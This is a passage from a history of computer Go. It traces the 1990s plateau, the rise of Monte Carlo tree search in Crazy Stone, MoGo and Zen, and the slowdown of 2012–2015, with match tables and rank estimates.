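The rate of improvement also depends on the start and end dates. From 1991 to 1997 the handicap fell by six stones, or one a year. If the count runs to 2000, the rate drops to two-thirds of a stone a year. The opponents also changed. The inseis of 1997 were about 6 dan, a rank stronger than the 5 dans of 1991, which would make the gain seven ranks in six years.

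The nine straight defeats at the end suggest that HandTalk's 1997 result overstated its strength. That result had implied a level between 5 and 6 kyu, while a program needs to be between 3 and 4 kyu to have an even chance against a 6 dan who gives it nine stones. At 60 Elo points per rank, a program two ranks weaker than that should win about a third of its games and lose nine in a row only about 3% of the time. The winners of 1998 to 2000 were therefore probably no stronger than HandTalk had appeared to be, and may have been weaker.

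In the same period, the three best programs played people after the FOST Cup, a tournament in Japan. HandTalk won its games and received a Japanese 3 kyu diploma, two or three ranks above its Ing result. Both tests involved few games, and opponents who had studied the program did far better against it.

Tournaments among programs revealed little about these weaknesses. According to the University of Alberta comparison, the top programs of 1988 mostly surrounded territory by simple rules. Goliath, Go Intellect and HandTalk then won by attacking and defending groups better. Go4++ won a large share of its games by taking territory efficiently, even if it gave up a few small groups. By 2000 most leading programs avoided fights, so their games did not expose the problems that a strong human would look for.

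### Fotland's estimates and the KGS ranks of 2005

Wedd's list has no full-board games before 1989, so estimates of earlier ranks depend on what people in the field believed at the time. Grace's conclusion that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 rests on figures from David Fotland and from the Go wiki Sensei's Library.

The match results are at least consistent with this. Counting back from HandTalk's 5 to 6 kyu in 1997 at one stone a year gives 15 to 16 kyu in 1987, much stronger than a beginner's 25 or 30 kyu. But the calculation assumes the rate it is meant to support, and the estimates for the 1980s are informed guesses, so both are weak evidence that progress was steady over three decades.

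KGS ranks are available from 2005. Grace charts the ranks of programs that entered the server's computer tournaments in 2005 and 2006, all of which are kyu ranks. Many other entrants had no rank, presumably because they had played too few games. GNU Go's best KGS rank, 5 kyu, is about the level implied by HandTalk's wins in 1997.

At one stone a year, programs should have reached 3 or 4 dan by 2005. KGS players' practice against the programs may explain part of the shortfall, but even an adjustment of several ranks would leave progress slower than in the 1990s. "One stone a year" is therefore an average over a long period that probably included a near standstill just before 2006.

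### Why faster computers hardly helped

Processor power kept doubling about every two years, but computer-go.info reports that from about 2000 to 2006 the increase had little effect on how well Go programs played. Unlike chess programs, which could use extra speed to search deeper, Go programs had no comparable way to use it.

The size of the game tree explains some of this. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. That is close to the best alpha-beta pruning should achieve, which is the square root of the number of legal moves, or 35 in a typical chess position. For Go, with 250 legal moves, the same calculation gives a factor of about 16. If computer speed doubles every two years, it increases eightfold in six years, which is enough to search a little more than one level deeper in chess but only about three-quarters of a level deeper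 in Go.

Most Go programs could not use even that much, because they did not search the whole board in this way. GNU Go had no full-board search. The Many Faces of Go had one, but in its deeper stages it considered only moves that settled the fate of weak groups. Faster processors allowed more local searches, which could settle more captures and connections, but they could not supply a missing pattern or correct a badly chosen weight. A deeper search would still have compared scores from an unreliable evaluation function.

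Programs could have avoided judging unfinished positions by searching to the end of the game, but they could not search that far. Bouzy and Cazenave tested how long a game must last before a simple count of stones and surrounded points gives the right score. Human games on the full board end after about 250 moves, when both players agree on who owns what. A program playing itself needed about 720 moves to fill the board enough for the simple count to work.

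Neither of two later hardware studies shows that hardware drove progress before 2006. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times the computing power is associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, but their data begin in 1990 and combine the standstill with results from later programs, which used extra power much better. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half of all progress relies on tests of programs from 2008 and 2011, which used Monte Carlo methods.

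### What people expected

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Around 1997, Fotland also said that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play smart, like a person.

Hut's estimate of a century was far more pessimistic than the trend in the match results. On Wedd's scale, HandTalk was about 13½ ranks below the best professionals in 1997. At one stone a year, a program would have caught up around 2011, and at the slower rate of two-thirds of a stone, around 2017. A few exhibition games were thin evidence for extrapolating that far, and the next several years would have made the extrapolation look worse. Still, to forecast a century's wait, one had to assume that existing methods would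 stall and that nobody would find a replacement for a very long time.

The introduction to the ICGA Journal's special issue on computer Go, the first issue of any journal devoted entirely to the subject, called the full-board search used in chess "powerless" in Go. It listed several competing approaches, none of which had become standard, and said the field was waiting for a breakthrough. Bouzy and Cazenave wrote that Go programmers were still looking for their equivalent of alpha-beta search, and expected it to be more complex than the methods used for other games. But their survey includes a very simple Monte Carlo program with hardly any Go knowledge that beat much more elaborate programs on the 9×9 board.

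## Monte Carlo tree search, 2006–2008

Monte Carlo programs evaluate a position by playing the game to the end many times. In each playout, the program chooses moves for both sides more or less at random until no useful moves remain, then counts the score. If Black wins 5,800 of 10,000 playouts, the position is worth 0.58 to Black. The program doesn't have to judge which groups are alive, the step that caused many errors in older programs, because one side has usually captured the dead stones by the end of a playout.

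Until 2006, Monte Carlo programs were weaker than the best pattern-based ones. That year Rémi Coulom in France, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in Hungary, published ways to combine playouts with a search tree. By the end of 2008, after several years of little progress, the best programs had improved from about 5 kyu to about 1 kyu or 1 dan on the full board.

### Random playouts before 2006

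Random sampling suits games with dice or shuffled cards, and researchers applied it to blackjack as early as 1973. In 1990, Bruce Abramson showed that even in games that, like Go, have no element of chance, the average result of random play is a useful guide to who is ahead, as Gelly and Silver (2011) recount in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*. The estimate is quick to calculate and needs no knowledge of the game, as Enzenberger (2004) notes in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*.

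Gobble, by the physicist Bernd Brügmann, was the first Go program to use the idea. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes how it applied simulated annealing, a search method modelled on the slow cooling of a material. Gobble ranked all moves by their average results, shuffled the ranking a little before each playout, and played the moves in that order. It shuffled less as playouts accumulated.

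Gobble also introduced the all-moves-as-first rule, a shortcut that became important later. The rule credits a playout's result to every move a player made in it, as if each had been the first. A playout in which Black makes 40 moves then updates the records of 40 moves instead of one. Gobble played at only about 25 kyu.

Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter wrote the first competitive Monte Carlo Go programs. In their playouts, both sides moved at random, except that neither could fill its own eyes. Without this exception, players would destroy their own living groups and the playouts might go on almost forever. Bouzy later added patterns, and his program Indigo won bronze medals on the full board at the 2004 and 2006 Computer Olympiads.

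Gelly and colleagues explain that random playouts help evaluate a position, despite their bad moves, because they distinguish positions where most reasonable continuations win from those where only one precise sequence does. This difference matters because real opponents also make mistakes. A fixed set of rules for choosing moves, even one that chose well 90% of the time, would be worse in one respect because it would always produce the same continuation from a given position, including the same mistakes. The estimate would then depend entirely on that one game.

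Random playouts have two sources of error, and running more playouts reduces only the first, sampling error. In an even position, the estimated win rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points with 100 playouts and about half a point with 10,000. The second source is the randomness of the moves themselves. Suppose Black makes a threat that only one of White's 60 legal replies stops. A random White plays that reply immediately in only one playout out of 60, so the threat looks excellent, although any competent opponent would answer it. Extra playouts only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise. To correct it, the program has to find the best reply and give it more weight.

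### Crazy Stone's search tree

Bouzy had already tried to grow a tree of moves and replies one level at a time, discarding the moves that looked worst at each level. The danger was that a good move might do badly in its first playouts, and the program would never look at it again. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed giving promising moves more playouts without ever dropping the others completely. His program, Crazy Stone, chose each move with a probability proportional to

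u = exp(−2.4 × (μ₀ − μ) / √(2(σ₀² + σ²))) + ε

where μ₀ and μ are the average scores of the best move and of the move in question, σ₀ and σ are the uncertainties of those averages, and ε is a small constant that keeps the probability above zero. Suppose a move is 5 points behind the best one and both averages are uncertain by 5 points. Leaving out ε, u is e^(−1.2), or about 0.30, so the move gets about 30% as many playouts as the best one. If more playouts reduce both uncertainties to 1 point and the gap remains, u falls to about 0.002 and the program almost ignores the move.

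Coulom also had to decide how to calculate a position's value from the moves below it in the tree. The average over all playouts underestimates the value because it includes bad moves the program tried. Using the value of the best-looking move instead gives an overestimate, because with few playouts that move is probably only the luckiest. In Coulom's measurements, after 128 playouts the average was 3.3 points too low and the maximum 37 points too high. After 262,144 playouts, both were within about 0.6 points. Crazy Stone therefore mixed the two and relied less on the average as playouts accumulated.

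On the 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won 61% of 100 games against Indigo. Against GNU Go it won 25% with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. These results suggest that extra time helped but do not establish it. The paper describes its margins of about 5 points as 95% intervals, but for 100 games that is one standard error, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. GNU Go needed only about 22 seconds a game, so Crazy Stone was much weaker for the same amount of computing.

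Coulom's program improved quickly enough to win the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin, ahead of GNU Go, Aya and Go Intellect. Against GNU Go, it had won through better whole-board play and lost mostly because some tactical sequences were too long for its search. Coulom wrote that a search tree covering the whole board did "not seem reasonable" for 19×19 Go, but his own program soon showed that it could work.

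### The UCT rule

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári approached the same problem through the multi-armed bandit, a standard puzzle in statistics in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible but has to try the others to find out which is best. They treated every position in the search tree as a bandit with one machine for each legal move, and named the method UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

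Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search repeat four phases until time runs out. In the descent, the program starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring moves until it leaves the tree stored in memory. In the playout, it continues from there to the end of the game. In the update, it adds the result to the record of every position it passed through during the descent. In the growth phase, it adds the first new position from the playout to the tree.

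UCT scores a move during the descent by the formula

score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries the player to move won, N is the number of playouts through the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries, whose win rates are still uncertain.

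Take c = 1 and a position with 100 playouts divided among three moves.

| Wins and tries | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries the third move next, although it has the lowest win rate, because ten tries give little evidence of its strength. If the move loses four times in a row, its record becomes 4 wins in 14 tries, its score falls to 0.86, below the other two, and the program switches to the second move. When time runs out, the program drops the bonus and plays the move with the highest win rate, which is still the first.

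This corrects the mistake about Black's threat. At first the program tries all 60 of White's replies, and Black wins nearly every playout. Once the reply that stops the threat is in the tree, White wins more often with it, so the program chooses it more often and the average for Black's threat drops towards its true value.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows, but making that chance small in Go can take far more playouts than any computer could run. They tested UCT on artificial game trees, not on Go. In those tests, plain Monte Carlo levelled off at a substantial error rate, while UCT found the right move with about as much computation as a complete alpha-beta search.

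Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and several colleagues developed MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, in France. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* lists practical advantages of UCT over alpha-beta. The program can stop at any moment and still have a sensible move ready, and its tree grows deepest where the play is most promising. MoGo recorded only who won each playout, whereas Crazy Stone had recorded the margin in points. Recording only the winner worked better. It favours safe moves when the program is ahead and risky ones when it is behind, as strong human players do.

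### Better playouts

MoGo's first version, with almost purely random playouts, had a rating of 1,647 on the 9×9 CGOS server, where GNU Go's fixed rating was 1,800. The tree search was therefore not enough to overtake the older programs. Its developers next made the playouts more like real Go, using four rules in order of priority:

1. If the opponent's last move left some stones with a single liberty, play a random move that saves them.
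2. Otherwise, look at the eight points around the last move. If any fits a small pattern, such as cutting two stones apart or bending around an enemy stone, play on one of them.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

With 70,000 playouts a move on 9×9, these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. They work mainly because they produce sequences in which one move answers another. When Wang and Gelly used the same patterns all over the board instead of near the last move, the estimates became less accurate. The improvement took several months of adjustments. *MoGo*, a set of slides by Gelly, Wang and colleagues, lists win rates of 65% for August 2006, 70.5% for September, 77.5% for October and 81% for November.

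Playouts do not need good moves, and making them stronger can make the program weaker. Stronger rules for choosing moves tend to play more predictably, so their mistakes recur in every playout instead of averaging out. They may also take longer to run. Programmers therefore had to test each new rule in complete games.

### Rapid action value estimation

A UCT program estimates the value of each move in each position separately. Most positions in the tree get far fewer playouts than they have legal moves, so the program often has to choose between moves it has barely tried. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) introduced rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which applies Gobble's all-moves-as-first rule at every position in the tree. RAVE adds a second, faster estimate of each move, based on all the playouts through that position in which the player made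 the move at any later time.

In an example from Gelly and colleagues, Black played a certain move immediately in only one of 12 playouts, and lost. But Black played the move at some point in nine playouts, and won seven. The direct estimate of the move's win rate is 0, and the RAVE estimate is 7/9, or 0.78.

The fast estimate can mislead, since a move that saves a string is worthless after the opponent has captured it. MoGo therefore combined the two:

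value = (1 − β) × direct estimate + β × RAVE estimate

One version of the weight was β = √(k / (3N + k)), where N is again the number of playouts through the position and k is the number of playouts at which both estimates count equally. With k = 1,000 and N = 12, β is 0.98 and the move in the example is worth 0.76. β falls to 0.5 at 1,000 playouts and to about 0.06 at 100,000.

In Gelly and Silver's tests, MoGo played matches of 2,300 games against GNU Go on a 9×9 board, with 3,000 playouts a move. It won 24% of games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it, depending on k. It did best with k at 1,000 or more, so the RAVE estimate was more reliable than the direct estimate until a position had received thousands of playouts.

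A further addition gave each new position starting values, as if the program had already run some playouts there. The best values came from a program that had learned by playing itself how good small arrangements of stones were. They raised the win rate from 60% to 69% and were worth about as much as 50 playouts evaluated with the all-moves-as-first rule. Gelly and Silver also derived a formula for β that minimises the expected error of the combined estimate. This formula added 80 Elo points on 9×9 and more than 100 on 19×19.

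With RAVE, MoGo played best when c was zero, which removes UCT's exploration bonus. This is probably because a move the program does not choose immediately often appears later in a playout, so its RAVE estimate keeps changing without deliberate exploration. Gelly and Silver tested this only up to tens of thousands of playouts per move, and thought the bonus might matter again with millions. UCT's convergence proof depends on the bonus, so it cannot explain why the strongest version of MoGo in these tests played well.

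### Learned patterns and the full board

A 19×19 board has several times as many legal moves as a 9×9 board, and playouts take longer. Even with 70,000 playouts a move, plain UCT divides them among too many moves. MoGo's developers first tried limiting the tree to moves near selected groups of stones. On the intermediate 13×13 board, this raised the win rate against GNU Go from 27% to 56%. They also let the program return to a promising move before it had tried all the others once, but the gain on 9×9 was small enough to be chance.

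Coulom, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, found a more general way to narrow the search. He treated each move in a game record as a contest in which the chosen move beat every other legal move. Each move has a set of features, such as its distance from the previous move, whether it captures something, and the shape of the stones around it. Each feature has a strength, and a move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. In one example, a move rescues a string just left with one liberty, a feature with a strength of 11.37. The move's four other features have strengths of 1.49, 2.84, 3.08 and 1.41, so its total strength is about 209. The probability that a strong player would choose a move is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all legal moves. If the other moves' strengths add up to 400, the probability is 209/609, or 34%.

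The program learned the strengths in about an hour from 652 games between strong players on KGS. When Coulom tested it on other games, its first choice matched the player's move 34.9% of the time. A program that simply played its first choice was still "terribly weak", because it made huge blunders between good-looking moves. But the probabilities were useful for guiding Crazy Stone's search. It used a simplified set of features to choose moves in playouts. It used the full set to decide which moves entered the tree, a method Coulom called progressive widening. At each position the search began with the most probable move, added a second after 40 playouts, a third after 96, and later ones at growing intervals. After 100,000 playouts it was considering only about 21 moves.

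The next table shows what each addition was worth against GNU Go. The Elo gains follow from the win rates by the standard formula.

| Addition | Program and board | Win rate before | Win rate after | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-guided playouts | MoGo, 9×9 | 41% | 80% | 300 |
| RAVE | MoGo, 9×9 | 24% | 50–60% | 200–270 |
| Learned starting values | MoGo, 9×9 | 60% | 69% | 70 |
| Learned patterns in playouts | Crazy Stone, 9×9 | 38% | 68% | 215 |
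| Progressive widening | Crazy Stone, 9×9 | 68% | 91% | 260 |
| Learned patterns in playouts | Crazy Stone, 19×19 | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| Progressive widening | Crazy Stone, 19×19 | 0% | 37.5% | Unknown |

These gains can't be added up, because the tests used different numbers of playouts and different versions of GNU Go, and some of the additions have similar effects. Most of the evidence comes from the small board. On 19×19, Crazy Stone lost all 192 games with plain playouts and all 192 with patterned ones, so the patterns may have helped, but not enough to win a game. When progressive widening reduced the number of moves in the tree, the program won more than a third of its games, and with four times as much thinking time it won 57%. This suggests that a tree covering the whole board was reasonable if it left out most of the moves.

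The new programs therefore still used Go knowledge to choose which moves to search and how to play out a game, but no longer to judge who was ahead. An error in a pattern now usually wasted some playouts, whereas an error in GNU Go's analysis could make the program evaluate a winning position as a losing one.

### First results, 2006–2008

MoGo led the 9×9 rankings on CGOS from August 2006. In February 2007 a version with RAVE and starting values was rated 1,960 with 3,000 playouts a move, 2,110 with 10,000 and 2,320 with ten minutes a game. By April a tuned version was rated 2,480, which was 680 points above GNU Go. Each of these ratings is slightly higher than MoGo's win rate against GNU Go alone would imply, so its strength did not come merely from exploiting GNU Go's weaknesses.

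The version released in 2007 was the first program to reach dan level on 9×9. On 19×19, it won the gold medal at that year's Computer Olympiad and reached 2 kyu on KGS, three ranks above GNU Go's best.

MoGo first beat a professional, Guo Juan (5p), on a 9×9 board in June 2007. According to computer-go.info, it won one of three blitz games, possibly played without komi, which would have given MoGo a small advantage. In March 2008, with more time, it won one of three even games against Catalin Taranu (5p). The 256-core computer intended for the match worked only in the game MoGo won. In September, MoGo lost two games to Zhou Junxun (9p), but Zhou reported that he realised at move 11 of the first game that his position was already lost, and that he escaped with a trick play.

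On the full board, the programs still needed large handicaps. The last column of this table gives the rank at which a program would have had an even chance of winning, calculated with Wedd's conversion rules.

| 2008 | Program and hardware | Professional | Handicap | Result | Rank tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | MoGo, partly 256 cores, partly 4 | Catalin Taranu, 5p | 9 stones | Lost | 2 kyu |
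| August | MoGo, 800 or 3,200 cores | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 9 stones | Won | 1 kyu |
| September | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 8 stones | Won | 1 kyu |
| September | MoGo, 800 cores | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 7 stones | Lost twice | 2 dan |
| September | MoGo, hardware not listed | Zhou Junxun, 9p | 7 stones | Lost | 2–3 dan |
| December | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 7 stones | Won | 1 dan |

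Seven games are too few to determine an exact rank, but the results are consistent with a level of about 1 kyu or 1 dan, slightly above MoGo's KGS rank the year before.

The match list's figure of 3,200 cores for MoGo in August may be wrong. For the September match against Kim, the list gives 200 nodes of four cores each, and Gelly and colleagues mention only a version of MoGo for 800 cores. The August figure may therefore come from counting 800 cores as 800 four-core nodes, in which case MoGo had 100 times as many cores as Crazy Stone, rather than 400 times.

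### Why more processors now helped

Older programs gained little from faster computers because a deeper search still relied on the same faulty evaluation of positions. In Monte Carlo tree search, extra time improves the evaluation. Each playout makes the averages more accurate, and each new position in the tree replaces some random replies with better ones. With random playouts on a 9×9 board, MoGo won 26% of its games against GNU Go at 5 seconds a move, 42% at 20 seconds and 51.5% at 60 seconds.

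Monte Carlo tree search is also easy to divide among processors. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide because it can skip a branch only if the results of earlier branches are already available, whereas a playout can start before others finish. On a machine with shared memory, each processor can run its own playouts and add the results to a common tree. Wang and Gelly found that four processors added about 100 Elo points on CGOS, and that dividing a fixed number of playouts among them made no significant difference to MoGo's strength. On a cluster, each machine builds its own tree, and the machines regularly average their results for positions near the root.

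Running playouts in parallel has limits, because a playout that starts before another has finished cannot use its result. As processors are added, the program spends more playouts on moves it would have abandoned if it had run the playouts one after another. In the extreme case, no tree forms and the program is running plain Monte Carlo.

A rough calculation suggests that the long delay between Gobble and MoGo was due to slow computers on 19×19 but much less so on 9×9, where a programmer in 1993 who had thought of tree search and RAVE could have written a strong program. In Coulom's tests of learned patterns, one processor ran about 15,500 playouts a second on an empty 9×9 board. If speed doubled every two years, a 1993 computer would have managed about 120. MoGo won 69% of its games against GNU Go with 3,000 playouts a move, which would have taken that computer about 25 seconds, slow but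 playable. On 19×19, Crazy Stone needed 32 minutes a game to win 37.5% of the time, and the same work in 1993 would have taken nearly three days.

When the playouts misjudged a long tactical sequence, even hundreds of processors could not correct the error. In the first of its September games against Kim, played with 15 minutes a side, MoGo tried to capture a string of stones in a ladder, a chase across the board in which the attacker keeps reducing the string to its last liberty. The ladder could not work because the string had one liberty too many. MoGo, running on 800 cores, kept up the chase from move 39 to move 73, and Kim won easily.

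## From weak to strong amateur, and the slowdown, 2008–2015

At the end of 2008, the best Go programs played at about 1 kyu or 1 dan and needed seven or eight handicap stones against a professional. Just over three years later, the program Zen held a 6-dan rank on KGS and had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap. After that, the best ranks and handicap results barely improved. In autumn 2015, while DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret, a German amateur 6 dan beat Zen three games to one.

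### Zen's climb on KGS

The Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima began studying computer Go in 2005. His program Zen unexpectedly won the 2009 Computer Olympiad in Pamplona on its debut. That August Ojima teamed up with Hideki Kato, who had been writing a program called Fudo Go and thought it would be very hard to beat Crazy Stone on his own. Both wanted to combine the advantages of Crazy Stone and MoGo, Kato told codecentric (2015), a German software company that sponsored a yearly match between a program and a leading amateur. Ojima wrote the main program, and Kato wrote a version that spread the search over several computers.

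The two ran several versions of Zen on KGS under separate accounts. Zen19 was the first program to hold 1 dan, 2 dan and then 3 dan for at least 20 rated games (yoyoma, 2010, *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, on the forum Life in 19×19). The same member announced later milestones in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). In the table, "15 seconds a move" means no main time and nine overtime periods of 15 seconds, so a player can think for longer only a few times in a game.

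| Date | Program or account | KGS rank | Time limit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2009 | Zen19 | 1 dan | Fast | Not listed |
| August 2010 | Zen19 | 3 dan | Fast | Not listed |
| August 2010 | Zen19N | Between 1 kyu and 1 dan | 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | Not listed |
| June 2011 | Crazy Stone | 5 dan for a few days, then 4 dan | 15 seconds a move | Not listed |
| June 2011 | Zen19D | 5 dan | 15 seconds a move | 26 cores in six PCs |
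| January 2012 | Zen19S | 5 dan | 20 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | Not listed |
| March 2012 | Zen19D | 6 dan | 15 seconds a move | 30 cores by November |
| October 2015 | Zen19S | Middle of 5 dan, by Kato's estimate | 1 hour, then 40 seconds a move | 64 cores in four PCs |

Zen19D won 62% of its first 58 rated games at 6 dan, so its promotion to that rank was not just a brief lucky streak. Crazy Stone also reached 6 dan, according to *Human-Computer Go challenge, starting this Saturday* (maproom, 2014).

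The highest ranks all come from fast games, where programs do better against people. In August 2010 Zen was at least two ranks weaker at slower limits, and in 2011 yoyoma estimated the usual difference at about one stone. Another member, Mike Novack, had noticed the same effect in The Many Faces of Go. One of the program's accounts had 30 minutes per game and another had 10 seconds per move. The average time per move was not very different, but the program did better against people at 10 seconds, probably because its opponents could not save time on easy moves for the hard ones.

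Some players did not believe the ranks. One watched The Many Faces of Go, ranked 1 dan, repeatedly play out short ladders that a 15 kyu should have known would fail. Another thought Zen's rank in slower games was much closer to its true strength than 3 dan. But a rank summarises results, so a program that wins half its games against 1 dans is a 1 dan under those conditions, even if some of its moves look like a beginner's. The stronger objection is that few serious games between people allow only 15 seconds a move.

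Grace found that the Zen19 account gained close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013, and got about the same rate from a list of ranks held by various programs. The table implies a faster rise of five ranks between mid-2009 and March 2012, or 1.8 a year. Some of the difference probably comes from hardware, because the table switches from Zen19 to Zen19D, which ran on a cluster. Grace's period also includes time after the fast gains ended in spring 2012.

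### Matches against people

Public matches show a similar rise. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a $1,000 bet. In a rerun in January 2012, with 90 minutes a side, Zen beat Tromp 3–1 on a single 12-core machine.

On 17 March 2012 Zen, running on 22 cores in four PCs, beat the 9-dan professional (9p) Masaki Takemiya twice, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four. Under Wedd's conversion rules, a program must be halfway between 5 and 6 dan to have an even chance against a 9p with four stones, which agrees well with Zen's KGS ranks that month. In other four-stone games that year listed on computer-go.info, Zen beat Chun-Hsun Chou (9p) and Yongil Ha (5p) but lost to Joanne Missingham (6p), and Crazy Stone won one of two games against Catalin Taranu (5p).

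From 2013, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the Nihon Ki-in held a yearly event called the Densei-sen, roughly "electronic holy war". The top two programs from the university's tournament, the UEC Cup, each played a 9-dan professional. Each side had 30 minutes, then 30 seconds a move. The results come from a list titled *Densei matches*, and the last column is based on Wedd's rules.

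| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Program's result | Rank tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 stones | Won by 2½ points | 5–6 dan |
| March 2013 | Zen | Yoshio Ishida | 4 stones | Resigned | 5–6 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones | Won by 2½ points | 5–6 dan |
| March 2014 | Zen | Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones | Resigned | 5–6 dan |
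| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho | 4 stones | Won by resignation | 5–6 dan |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho | 3 stones | Resigned | 6–7 dan |

The margin of 2½ points does not mean that Crazy Stone barely won, because Monte Carlo programs give away points when they are ahead.

The matches against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan and eleven-time German champion, tested programs in even games at slow time limits. The mathematician Ingo Althöfer organised these best-of-five matches. In October 2014 Dickhut played Crazy Stone, with an hour a side and then 40 seconds a move. Coulom told codecentric (2014) that Crazy Stone was clearly weaker and would probably lose every game. He had planned to use a 20-core machine that ran about 40,000 playouts a second, but it was not available, so he used his own six-core desktop. Crazy Stone won the first game, in which Dickhut experimented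 in the opening and played carelessly. Dickhut won the next three.

Dickhut played Zen a year later, and the match went the same way. Zen won the first game by 1½ points (Bonobo, 2015, *codecentric go challenge 2015*) and lost the other three. It had 64 cores, more than ten times as many as Crazy Stone had used. Kato had put Zen's chances at 25% or less, because Zen was at least 200 Elo points weaker than Dickhut at these time limits. A 200-point gap gives the weaker player about a 24% chance of winning one game, but only about a 10% chance of winning a best-of-five match.

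Eight games are too few to confirm a gap of that size. If the players had been equal, Dickhut would have won both matches by 3–1 or better about one time in ten. Zen's other even games in 2015 add a little evidence. It won two of three against Wen-Chih Chen (6 dan), lost one to Yung-Hao Hung (6 dan), and lost both games against Rita Pocsai (5 dan). Including that year's match against Dickhut, Zen won three of ten games against 5 and 6 dans, which is consistent with a level of about 5 dan.

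### How much progress slowed

After the 2014 match, Coulom told codecentric (2014) that the top programs had made no progress for almost two years. A year later, Kato strongly agreed that there had been relatively little progress. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) also wrote that progress had slowed. They had helped develop the program Fuego and still expected programs like it to match the best human players eventually.

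Three measures allow a comparison of the years before and after March 2012.

| Measure | Before | From March 2012 to the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank held on KGS, in fast games | 1.8 ranks a year from mid-2009 | Less than 0.3 ranks a year |
| Zen's rank in slower games | 2.8 ranks a year from August 2010 to January 2012 | About 0.1 ranks a year |
| Hardest test passed against a professional, by Wedd's rules | 1.4 ranks a year from December 2008 | No gain |

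The first measure gives only an upper limit because KGS displays whole ranks. Zen could have gained nearly one rank within 6 dan in three and three-quarter years without its displayed rank changing. The rate therefore fell to at most about a quarter of Grace's one dan a year, and to less than a sixth of the best accounts' 1.8 ranks a year. Zen reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks.

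The four-stone games against professionals offer another check. In 2012 Zen and Crazy Stone won six of the eight such games listed at computer-go.info. From 2013 to 2015 Zen, Crazy Stone and DolBaram won only four of eleven, excluding a 2013 event for which the list does not show which program played which game. The drop could easily be chance, but a substantial improvement is harder to reconcile with these results. If programs had an even chance at four stones in 2012 and then gained a full stone, they should have won about three-quarters of the later games, and they would have won four or fewer of the eleven only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the later professionals were no stronger and knew the programs no better than the earlier ones, which may be wrong. Even so, it makes steady progress of a stone a year very unlikely.

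Better hardware could explain the small gain. Zen gained about half a rank in slower games between January 2012 and Kato's estimate. On KGS, it had 30 cores in late 2012 and 64 in October 2015, about one doubling. For programs of 2008, a doubling added about 100 Elo points, or roughly half a rank at this level. The extra cores of 2015 were spread over several machines, where they help less, but the processors were also newer.

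Other factors would have hidden some progress. The 2015 estimate is for games with an hour a side instead of 20 minutes, and longer games favour people. Regular players on KGS also had three more years to learn how Zen played. Dickhut, who knew the 2012 version, thought Zen had matured considerably. He also noticed new programs such as DolBaram and Abakus, and thought the second tier had partly caught up with the leaders. Coulom's comparison gives more support to a plateau. He used the commercial Crazy Stone of 2013 against Dickhut because his latest experimental version was "not much stronger".

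The data therefore rule out growth at the old rate but cannot distinguish a complete halt from a gain of a quarter of a stone a year. Ratings from the program-only server CGOS would have been the best way to tell, but the server was out of operation from 2012 to 2015, according to *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) by Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya. When it returned, its time limit for 19×19 games was 15 minutes instead of 20, so the ratings from before and after the gap are not fully comparable. Tournament results don't settle the question either. Zen won every yearly championship on KGS from 2011 to 2017, as *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* records, but that only shows that it stayed ahead of its rivals.

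### Playouts that misjudged fights

Coulom attributed Crazy Stone's losses to Dickhut in the second and fourth games to big errors in its playouts. He said the program became "completely confused" whenever the playouts were wrong about whether a group would live or die. In the fourth game, a white group on the right side of the board was dead by move 81, but Crazy Stone failed to detect this. A network fault had also left a second copy of the program running and using processor time. Coulom did not think this mattered much, because he believed Crazy Stone would have played badly in that position even with 1,000 times the computing power.

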